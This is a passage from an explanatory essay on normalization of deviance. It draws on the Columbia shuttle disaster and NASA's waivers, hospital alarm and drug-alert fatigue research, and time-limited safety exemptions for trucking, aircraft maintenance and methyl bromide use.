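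People also underestimate danger when they see near misses as "disasters that did not occur", according to later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Smelser's slide about 112 flights without dangerous damage described the record this way. The same record included Atlantis's 1988 flight, which he could have presented as a disaster that nearly happened.

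### Three requests for pictures

On the second day of Columbia's flight, analysts saw the strike on film. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. The analysts' chair, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to seek military pictures of the wing in orbit. On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned in a second request. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a third, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

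The military began preparing to take pictures on the seventh day. Ham then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, and none of the managers knew of one. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never directly asked the engineers who were analysing the strike whether the request came from them.

Those engineers learned that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. NASA had reversed the burden of proof by requiring them to prove that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to find out. In 1988, by contrast, as soon as Mission Control learned of the strike on Atlantis, it asked the crew to inspect the orbiter.

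According to notes from the time, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it", but nobody had checked whether that was true. NASA later calculated for the Board that it could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew ran out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air. A rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, though nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could see.

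The engineers' own analysis made refusal easier. They used a computer model called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model had exaggerated damage in small tests and left out the tiles' denser lower layer. Their briefing first took 40 minutes, but the management team heard a three-minute version. The doubts about the model never reached the managers in full, which was another case of structural secrecy.

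### What a waiver meant

The shuttle programme that made the foam decisions had also accepted thousands of other risks in writing. NASA kept a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could endanger a flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the list tracked 5,396 hazards, and 4,222 of them involved parts whose failure would destroy the orbiter and crew. These were rated Criticality 1 or, if the part had a backup, 1R. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222, or 77 percent. More than 36 percent of those waivers, over 1,160, had gone ten years without a review.

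NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and the shuttle then flew with the part as it was. Some waivers were unavoidable (an orbiter has only one heat shield, for example), so not all 3,233 were reckless. But a waiver could last indefinitely, because its justification held until someone paid for a better part. The Board noted that the shuttle programme had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA also rejected or deferred nearly all the safety upgrades it had proposed in 2000.

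People also stop learning much from a register this large. To review every waiver once a year, NASA would have had to get through about 13 each working day. Only the most expert users could search the waiver section of its database effectively. Because three-quarters of the most dangerous items had waivers, a manager learned almost nothing from knowing that a particular item had one.

A ranking by risk would have helped. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that 15 percent of the tiled area accounted for about 85 percent of the risk from tile failure. NASA praised their work but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it.

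NASA also kept poor records on foam. It had a hazard report on debris strikes, but no procedure required anyone to update it after an anomaly, and nobody updated it after STS-112. The problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, so when they declined to call the STS-112 loss an anomaly, they also kept it out of the data an analyst would have used to spot a trend. The Board did not blame the accident on any single waiver, so the waiver figures are better evidence of how NASA managed risk in general than of why Columbia was lost.

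### A safety office that depended on the programme

The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office that was independent of NASA's programmes and had direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986, but the Board found that it lacked that authority. Each spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The programmes they oversaw provided much of their funding, so the shuttle programme could decide how much safety oversight to pay for.

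In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization" and recommended central funding, which NASA had still not adopted by Columbia's final flight. An outside review team in 1999 repeated the point about independence and warned that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and also ran a pre-launch review that covered the chief's own work.

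Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's foam strike but raised few questions. NASA's highest safety official had challenged the wording at the October review, but deferred to the shuttle managers when a colleague asked about getting pictures.

Independence alone might not have been enough. The safety office at headquarters depended less on the programme's budget than the safety staff at the centres did, yet it had produced the 99 percent estimate. Safety staff also need time and expertise to do their own analysis, and the Board found that they lacked the resources and capability.

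The Board recommended a technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, like those it had seen in the Navy's submarine programmes. The authority would control all waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. After STS-112, managers who needed the next launch to go ahead had made that decision.

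## Hospital alarms: why frequent warnings get overridden

NASA's managers dealt with foam strikes in formal reviews a few times a year, whereas a nurse or doctor may override dozens of warnings in a shift, usually alone and within seconds. Hospital computers log most of these warnings, so researchers can count the overrides and check how many were sensible.

Some overrides and missed alarms have been fatal. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no staff on the unit remembered hearing. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 events related to alarm fatigue and 80 resulting deaths between 2009 and 2012, according to *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses* (2025).

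### The arithmetic of a rare danger

A warning device's sensitivity is the share of real dangers that set it off. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set it off anyway. The base rate is how often danger is present in the cases it checks. Together these determine the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of warnings that are real:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

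Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 500 checks, and the device has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average, 100,000 checks would turn out like this:

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 198 | 4,990 | 5,188 |
| No warning | 2 | 94,810 | 94,812 |

Of the 5,188 warnings, 198 are real, a predictive value of about 3.8 percent. The device misses only 2 of the 200 dangerous cases, but safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1, so a 5 percent false-alarm rate produces 4,990 false warnings. Catching every dangerous case would raise the predictive value only to 3.9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent would raise it to 28 percent.

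A warning that is usually false can still be worth heeding. This one raises the probability of danger from 0.2 percent to 3.8 percent, about nineteen times. Checking is worthwhile if missing a real danger would be more than about 26 times as harmful as making a check. A stopped heart easily meets that test, but a mild rash may not. Every check also takes time from other patients.

Someone who dismissed every warning from this device would be right 96 percent of the time and would rarely see harm follow, which is how departing from a standard comes to feel normal. But the risk accumulates over many warnings. If each of the sixty approval requests facing the hospital's duty officer independently had a 96 percent chance of being harmless, the chance that all sixty were harmless would be only about 10 percent. The same arithmetic applies to software agents' requests for permission.

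### Alarms at the bedside

Drew's team recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. Four nurse-researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recorded heart traces and judged 88.8 percent of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm.

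Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm, generally warrants drug treatment only if it lasts 30 seconds. One patient had 334 true alarms for it, but an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 3,527 tachycardia alarms, 12 (about 1 in 300) were true and lasted long enough to treat, and all 12 were life-threatening.

One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45 percent of the alarms the researchers checked. The 88.8 percent figure therefore depends heavily on that patient and may be a poor guide to other hospitals.

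Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, examined whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children and counted the needless alarms each child's monitor had given in the previous two hours. They then timed the nurse's response to the next potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Their statistical model gave these response times, in minutes:

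| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Only 12.9 percent of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care called for any action, and on the ward only 1.0 percent did. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient's monitor has sounded 80 times may simply be busier.

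Judging by the raw times from the ward, nurses who had heard many needless alarms seem to have answered some promptly and left others for about an hour or more, rather than slowing down generally. After 80 or more needless alarms, the median response took 8.3 minutes, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8. The nurses may have known which alarms could wait, or they may have lost track. It is hard to tell with only 58 alarms in the busiest group.

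### Drug alerts and justified overrides

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. Reviewers, often pharmacists, then checked patients' records and judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. All five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

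How often an override is justified depends heavily on the type of alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* covers 157,483 alerts on about two million orders. Reviewers approved 53 percent of the overrides, but the rate was 92 percent for allergy alerts and only 12 percent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function.

Even for one type of alert, the override rate is a poor measure of whether clinicians are making mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that reviewers at a large teaching hospital found only 2.2 percent of kidney alert overrides appropriate. EHRIntelligence describes a later study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where clinicians overrode every one of about 42,000 kidney alerts in 2017 and 2018. Reviewers judged that only 12.5 percent of the dose-change alerts were appropriate, and they approved 90.5 percent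 of the overrides of those alerts. Because the clinicians overrode everything, their responses did not distinguish the roughly one override in ten that was a mistake from the rest.

### Failing attention or reasonable disregard

Frequent warnings might lead to overrides because people can no longer attend to them all and so miss important ones, which is alarm fatigue in the strict sense. Alternatively, people may have learned that a particular warning is uninformative and reasonably stopped acting on it. If clinicians are using judgement, their response should depend on how informative an alert is, whereas if their attention is failing, they should miss important alerts more often when unimportant ones arrive at the same time.

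*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept each one. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

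Doctors may be disregarding repeated reminders for a good reason, since they learn little from seeing a reminder they have already considered. The effect of getting more reminders overall fits either explanation, because clinicians who get more reminders may also get less useful ones.

Ancker's team also followed six new reminders to see whether clinicians gradually became used to them. Only one showed an early peak and then a drop. It was for flu vaccines, and such a reminder becomes less relevant as the season goes on and more patients have been vaccinated elsewhere. This is evidence against simple habituation, though from only six reminders. In an earlier trial cited in the paper, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

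*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) provides better evidence of judgement. The alerts appeared when a doctor prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Doctors accepted 63 percent of 2,361 alerts, with no sustained decline between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 40 percent when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 96 percent (calculated from the study's counts) when the patient had not. The gap would not be that large if doctors had stopped reading the alerts.

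It is less clear whether the doctors' reasoning was sound. If a patient has taken a drug safely since someone recorded an allergy to it, the allergy record is probably wrong. But if a drug only occasionally causes a side effect, a patient's not having had it yet is much weaker evidence that the drug is safe for them. Shuttle managers similarly inferred that foam strikes were safe because earlier ones had done no serious damage.

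At another institution, clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). When the recorded reaction was life-threatening, they still overrode 98.5 percent. If clinicians had been reading the alerts carefully, the two rates would probably have differed more, although some of the allergy records may have been wrong.

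Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patients' charts in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Those extra alerts did not make the interaction any less dangerous, so failing attention can explain the pattern but judgement about the interaction can't.

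Nurses' behaviour shows signs of both. Bonafide's team later filmed the care of 100 children, and HealthDay reports that nurses responded more slowly with each hour of a shift. Their median response time was 12 minutes when family members were present and 6 minutes when they were not, presumably because a parent could call for help. Even the slowing over a shift is ambiguous, since by the eighth hour a nurse knows which of a patient's alarms tend to be false.

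Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important", and no delay harmed a child. But only about 55 of the more than 11,000 alarms needed action. With no harm in 55 cases, the risk of harm in each could still be as high as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Two nursing researchers, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

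Interviews suggest that reasonable disregard for alarms can turn into inattention. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an intensive care nurse described silencing a familiar alarm without checking the patient. Another recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. The alarm was off, so nobody noticed in time, and the patient survived but recovered poorly. Some hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them. Their responses would look like a success in a survey that asked only about fatigue.

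Most overrides are probably reasonable, because so many of the warnings are uninformative. Failing attention may still explain a good share of the harmful ones. Telling staff to be more vigilant does not make useless warnings informative, and it demands attention they are already short of.

### Removing and grading warnings

Hospitals can remove many alarms by adjusting their settings. One patient in Drew's study had a persistent irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was set at 130. In six days, the monitor produced more than 30,000 alarms for these two conditions. Staff could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the alarm for the known irregular rhythm into a silent message.

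A short delay before an alarm sounds can also help. In the cardiac unit, 91 percent of alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart muscle lasted a minute or less, although doctors diagnose a shortage only if the monitored change lasts at least a minute. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms at a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. These figures indicate how many alarms a delay could remove, but they don't measure how patients would fare. A delay would also mean that staff are alerted later in a real emergency.

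A hospital that raises an alarm limit can check its past recordings for real emergencies that the new limit would have caught late or missed. This is a way to show that the hospital is learning rather than normalizing deviance.

A lower override rate for drug alerts doesn't necessarily mean that people are reading them more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent, so acceptance doubled from 7 to 14 percent. But if the hospital had simply removed half its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those, acceptance would have doubled even if nobody read the rest more carefully. Comparing how many important alerts people acted on before and after the change would be more informative.

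Acceptance can be much higher when alerts are screened. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), clinicians at practices that filtered alerts to limit unimportant ones accepted 40 percent of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, compared with fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts in Ancker's study. The two groups used different software and saw different patients, so screening may explain only part of the gap.

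Grading alerts by risk lets a hospital reserve interruptions for serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that used three levels. The system intercepted 96.9 percent of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2 percent of those that triggered a warning and 1 percent of those that triggered a reminder. Fewer than 3 percent of alerts were mandatory. The levels covered different problems, so the labels alone do not explain the gap. The hospital could probably drop many of the reminders, since more than 52,000 of them changed only 517 prescriptions.

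Too many alerts can also lead staff to bypass the safety system altogether. Infusion pumps have a library of safe dose limits, which staff can choose not to use. Hospitals with more pump alerts tended to use the library less, according to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), though the correlation was weak (−0.24) and does not show which caused which. There is still a case for keeping drug alerts. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with such alerts reduce medication errors.

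### Hard stops and delayed treatment

A hard stop blocks an order outright or until a third party approves it. A soft stop lets the clinician continue after giving a reason. Three of four studies that compared them favoured hard stops, according to a Yale review described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

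The review also found workarounds. Clinicians in one study avoided a note template because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for the block. False data deprives the hospital of the protection and leaves a record in which a dangerous order appears to comply. One study suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stops because they were rare.

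Henry Ford Health System in Detroit took override decisions away from the person placing the order. It blocked inappropriate urine cultures for patients with catheters, and only the medical director of infection prevention could approve an override, after reviewing the case. The director's role is close to that of a technical authority. AONL's *EMR ‘hard stop’ reduces CAUTI rates* reports an 86 percent fall in catheter-related urinary infections. Since doctors use the cultures to detect infections, some of that fall may reflect less testing rather than fewer infections. Unlike most urine cultures, some treatments also can't wait for a case review.

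*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that showed what can go wrong when treatment is urgent. The trial tested a near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding. The alert declared the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could use this exception by phoning a pharmacist. They could also proceed without a call by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, but did so only seven times.

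The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. Clinicians who received the alert did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual practice. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end of the study.

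The block also interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, went without preventive doses of it. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. The alert had fired for only 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had treatment delayed or missed. The researchers found no resulting injury in the four patients' records, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

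Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had counted the bleeding it prevented. The alert was losing its effect on prescribing while still delaying needed treatment. A log of overrides would not have shown those delays, since they happened when clinicians did not override the block or did so too late. The researchers found them by checking every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed.

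## Exemptions with time limits: truck drivers, aircraft and a banned fumigant

NASA's waivers had no expiry date, and more than a thousand of them went ten years without a review. An obvious remedy is to give an exception an end date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. Regulators have tried this with exceptions, usually called "exemptions" or "relief", to rules on truck drivers' hours, broken aircraft equipment and a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. One 30-day exemption for truck drivers still lasted 31 months.

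### Emergency relief for truck drivers

American truck drivers may normally drive for up to 11 hours between rests of at least 10 hours and must finish driving within 14 hours of starting work. Since 1992, a declared emergency has automatically suspended these limits, along with many other safety rules, for drivers bringing direct assistance. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, can extend the suspension.

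On 13 March 2020, the President declared a national emergency over COVID-19. The same day, FMCSA's *Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2020) lifted the limits for drivers carrying medical supplies, masks, food for emergency restocking and similar loads. It also lifted rules on vehicle inspection and driver qualifications, but kept drug testing, licensing and insurance requirements. Routine deliveries did not qualify. The relief was to end by 12 April.

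FMCSA extended the exemption at least ten times, and it ran until 15 October 2022. From September 2021 the exemption lifted only the limits on drivers' hours, so the other safety rules applied again. But by then the agency had also added livestock, animal feed and fuel to the list of qualifying loads.

For nearly eighteen months, FMCSA did not ask anyone to report using the relief. Its enforcement director, Joe DeLorenzo, said of how truckers were using it, "The problem right now is that we really don't know," according to Land Line's *FMCSA emergency declaration reporting requirement due Oct. 5*. The agency then required monthly reports. FMCSA's *Acknowledgement of Use of COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Relief* lists 875, 421, 355, 504, 314 and 390 reports for the months from September 2021 to February 2022, an average of about 477. When the agency first sought approval to collect the reports,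 it used a stand-in figure of 203,894 respondents, more than 400 times that average, though it acknowledged that the figure was probably too high.

The low count may partly reflect carriers that used the exemption without reporting it. But two months into the pandemic, Lockridge (2020) reported in *FMCSA Extends COVID-19 Emergency Declaration for Trucking* that many eligible fleets were choosing not to use it.

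In May 2022, FMCSA gave "substantial ongoing use" as one reason for again extending the COVID-19 relief from driving-hour limits. Use is poor evidence of need, because a carrier may use an exemption simply for the convenience of longer hours. FMCSA's *Assessment of the Continued Need for COVID-19 Emergency Declaration* (2022) reports that use of the relief for COVID-19 medical and sanitation supplies fell by almost half between October 2021 and July 2022. By then, the main loads were groceries and livestock. Two and a half years after granting the relief, the agency asked the public whether this use still fitted its purpose.

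### Two known crashes

By August 2022, FMCSA knew of two crashes involving drivers who were using the relief, according to Land Line's *FMCSA reports two crashes under emergency declaration since March 2020*. Both were driving propane delivery trucks. One admitted falling asleep, and the truck rolled over, causing minor injuries. The other admitted being tired and backed into a building.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that the lack of crashes showed that drivers could safely have more flexible hours. But nobody knew how many trips drivers had made under the relief, so nobody could tell whether two crashes was a low number. Even after reporting began, carriers gave only a range for their number of trips, and the highest range was "over 50". FMCSA heard about the crashes only from state officials or the carriers, and may have missed others. Both known crashes involved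 the danger that limits on hours are meant to prevent, although it is unclear how long either driver had been on the road.

Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, was more cautious than the drivers' association. He told Congress that the waivers were justified but that he would want more data before concluding that they had no effect on safety. FMCSA collected its usage data for internal purposes and did not plan to publish it. In January 2023, the Consumer Federation of America (2023) and other safety advocates asked the agency to release it.

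CDLLife, a trucking news site, reports that many smaller carriers and livestock haulers wanted to keep the relief, while the American Trucking Associations asked FMCSA to end it. Most of the association's members no longer thought they needed it, and some feared that others would use it to get around the normal limits. Businesses seldom ask a regulator to restore a restriction on them, but a carrier that keeps to the normal hours has reason to object when its competitors exceed them.

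The relief ended when FMCSA let its last extension run out, while the presidential emergency declaration was still in force. Land Line's *FMCSA’s COVID-19 emergency declaration expires without extension* reports that two days later the agency had not confirmed the expiry, though its website no longer listed the waiver.

### Shorter relief and the cost of asking again

In October 2020, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of vehicle inspectors, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to narrow its emergency exemptions. It argued that suspending rules on safe driving did nothing to speed up deliveries. FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2022) accepted much of this argument. The agency warned that automatically suspending rules that did not hinder aid could encourage "an unwelcome indifference to compliance with safety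 regulations". It proposed cutting the automatic relief that follows a governor's emergency declaration from 30 days to 5, and restricting that relief to the limits on drivers' hours.

Of the 29 organisations and individuals who commented, 22 opposed the 5-day limit, including the inspectors' alliance. The opponents argued that it would force responders to prepare an extension request when they should be organising relief. FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) set the limit at 14 days, effective 12 December 2023. Under the rule, labour strikes, driver shortages and inflation generally do not count as emergencies unless they immediately threaten human life. Some governors had defined emergencies more broadly, and one declaration covered all interstate shipments in December to help increase the supply of toys and other goods for Christmas.

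Opponents pointed out that FMCSA had no evidence the old exemptions had made roads less safe. The agency conceded this, but replied that it also had no evidence that relief work required lifting every safety rule. It put the burden of proof back on those who wanted an exemption, who would have to show a specific need to lift a rule. This was reasonable, because FMCSA had collected too little data for the lack of evidence of harm to mean much.

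However, the new rule would not have shortened the COVID-19 relief. The 2020 exemption followed a presidential declaration, and under the 2023 rule such a declaration still suspends the full set of rules for 30 days. FMCSA also kept its power to extend any emergency relief, with no maximum number of extensions. When it grants an extension, the agency may require carriers to report their use of the relief, but it does not have to.

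The shorter limit soon caused problems. After a ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, FMCSA extended the relief four times. In *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions; Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026), FMCSA acknowledges that it sometimes decided on extensions very close to the deadline, leaving drivers unsure whether the relief would continue. State officials had to justify an extension before they knew how much longer they would need the relief. In January 2026, the agency proposed returning to a 30-day limit while still lifting only the limits on hours. In late August 2026, the online federal code (eCFR) still listed a 14-day limit.

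FMCSA had estimated that extension requests would cost applicants a total of $1,011 a year, assuming 50 requests that took 15 minutes each. An association of state transportation officials called the agency's paperwork estimates "unrealistically low". The figure covered the time spent on each request, but not the time state officials spend getting it approved or the delay in aid while drivers wait.

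The proposal looks more like learning than normalization, since FMCSA gave written reasons based on particular disasters and kept the narrower scope. A count of refused extension requests would help show whether the 14-day limit was useful. The limit mostly adds delay if the agency approves nearly every request, but if it refuses a fair number, the limit is ending exemptions that would otherwise have continued without good reason.

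### Flying with broken equipment

An airliner has thousands of parts, and cancelling a flight whenever one fails would make little sense. An aircraft does not need working de-icing equipment on a flight that will meet no ice, for example. Airlines therefore keep a minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken during a flight and under what conditions. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the system works:

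1. A board of FAA specialists develops a master list for each type of aircraft, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. The board usually does this while the FAA is first certifying the aircraft.
2. Each airline writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never looser. An FAA inspector must approve the list and any changes to it.
3. When something breaks, staff record the fault and check the list. If the item affects airworthiness and is not on the list, the aircraft may not fly.
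4. If the item is on the list, staff follow the conditions for flying without it. Mechanics may have to disconnect a device, or pilots may have to stay below a certain altitude.
5. The airline repairs the item before its deadline, or stops flying the aircraft.

The list gives each item one of four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | A period set for the particular item |
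| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The repair period starts the day after someone records the fault. If a pilot reports a category B fault on the morning of 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it.

Under the FAA's standard authorization, an airline may extend a category B or C deadline once on its own authority, but must tell the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval. The airline may not extend category A or D deadlines on its own authority. It also needs a plan for bringing the aircraft, parts and mechanics together to make the repair.

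People who did not make the decision also learn about the fault. Pilots must be able to consult the list before every flight, and staff put a notice on the broken item. At NASA, by contrast, the officials who approved Challenger's last launch had not heard of the launch constraint on its boosters.

Long before any particular flight, engineers and regulators list the equipment an aircraft can safely fly without. A mechanic with a full aeroplane waiting at the gate only has to find the item on the list and follow the conditions. This leaves less room for production pressure than having the mechanic judge each fault afresh, though someone could still choose the wrong entry or fail to follow it.

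### Airlines accused of ignoring the list

The FAA alleged that American Airlines used the wrong entries on its list in December 2007 to return two MD-83 aircraft to service. The airline then flew them 58 times in violation of the rules, according to AviationPros' *FAA Seeks Penalties Against American Airlines for Deferred Maintenance, Other Violations*. After improperly putting off a repair to one plane's autopilot system, the airline flew that plane eight times in airspace that should have been off limits. The FAA proposed a $7.1 million penalty for these and other alleged violations, and accused the airline of "intentionally continuing to fly". American disputed the findings and called the penalty excessive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA seeks $7 million in fines from American Airlines*.

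AviationPros' *FAA Proposes $66,000 Civil Penalty against Centurion Air Cargo, Inc* describes a simpler allegation, that the cargo airline flew an MD-11 at least 12 times in a week without following the procedures in its list for a fault in the fuel quantity system.

Some faults remain for months. The FAA alleged that Delta flew an Airbus A320 with a broken cockpit floodlight socket 884 times, or about four times a day, between May 2010 and January 2011, according to AINonline's *FAA Proposes Mx Penalties Against Airlines* (2012). Even a 120-day deadline would have passed in September. The FAA proposed a $300,000 penalty, or about $340 a flight, which is probably much less than the cost of cancelling one. It proposed a much larger penalty per flight, about $34,000, for a Boeing 737 that Delta allegedly flew 20 times with a chipped nose cone after an FAA inspector had reported the damage.

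A repair deadline gives an inspector a simple test, although it does not physically stop an aircraft from taking off. Anyone with the maintenance log and a calendar can tell whether a repair is late. If a fault had no deadline, an inspector would find it much harder to prove that the airline had been too relaxed about it.

These cases do not show how common such violations are. The FAA knows only about the ones it finds, and calculating a rate would also require the number of repairs that airlines put off but completed on time. The agency continues to find violations, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed fining Southern Airways Express $263,750 for allegedly making 29 commercial flights with a malfunctioning autopilot.

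### Methyl bromide and the yearly request

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, weeds and diseases before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Millers have also used it to fumigate flour mills. Because it damages the ozone layer, countries agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, with exemptions for certain uses.

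One exemption covers "critical uses", and governments must request it for a set quantity and a particular crop or purpose. In the United States, growers' associations first applied to the Environmental Protection Agency with evidence about their crops and the alternatives. The government then submitted a nomination, often about two years before the growing season. A committee of technical experts working under the treaty reviewed each nomination and could recommend a smaller amount or none. The treaty's members then made the decision at their annual meeting.

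Under Decision IX/6, which the members adopted in 1997, a government must show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. It must also show that users are limiting their use and emissions, that existing stocks cannot meet the need, and that researchers are working on substitutes. The last requirement matters most for keeping the exemption temporary, because the applicant must address the cause of the exemption as well as show that the cause still exists.

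The system started badly. For 2005, the United States received permission to use about 37 percent of its 1991 consumption, although in the two years before the ban the treaty had limited its production and imports to 30 percent. (Part of the 2005 amount was to come from stocks.) Members had disagreed so strongly over the first requests that they held an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle them. The approved US amounts then fell every year:

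| Year | US critical uses approved (tonnes, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,600 |
| 2006 | 8,100 |
| 2007 | 6,700 |
| 2008 | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 560 |
| 2014 | 440 |
| 2015 | 380 |
| 2016 | 230 |
| 2017 | 0 |

Growers' need for methyl bromide fell over the same period. Many switched to other fumigants, such as mixtures containing chloropicrin, while mills adopted sulfuryl fluoride or heat treatment. The figures alone don't establish how much of the decline was due to the yearly review, but the review probably caused some of it, since chemical companies and growers had more reason to invest in substitutes when they knew that next year's allowance would be smaller.

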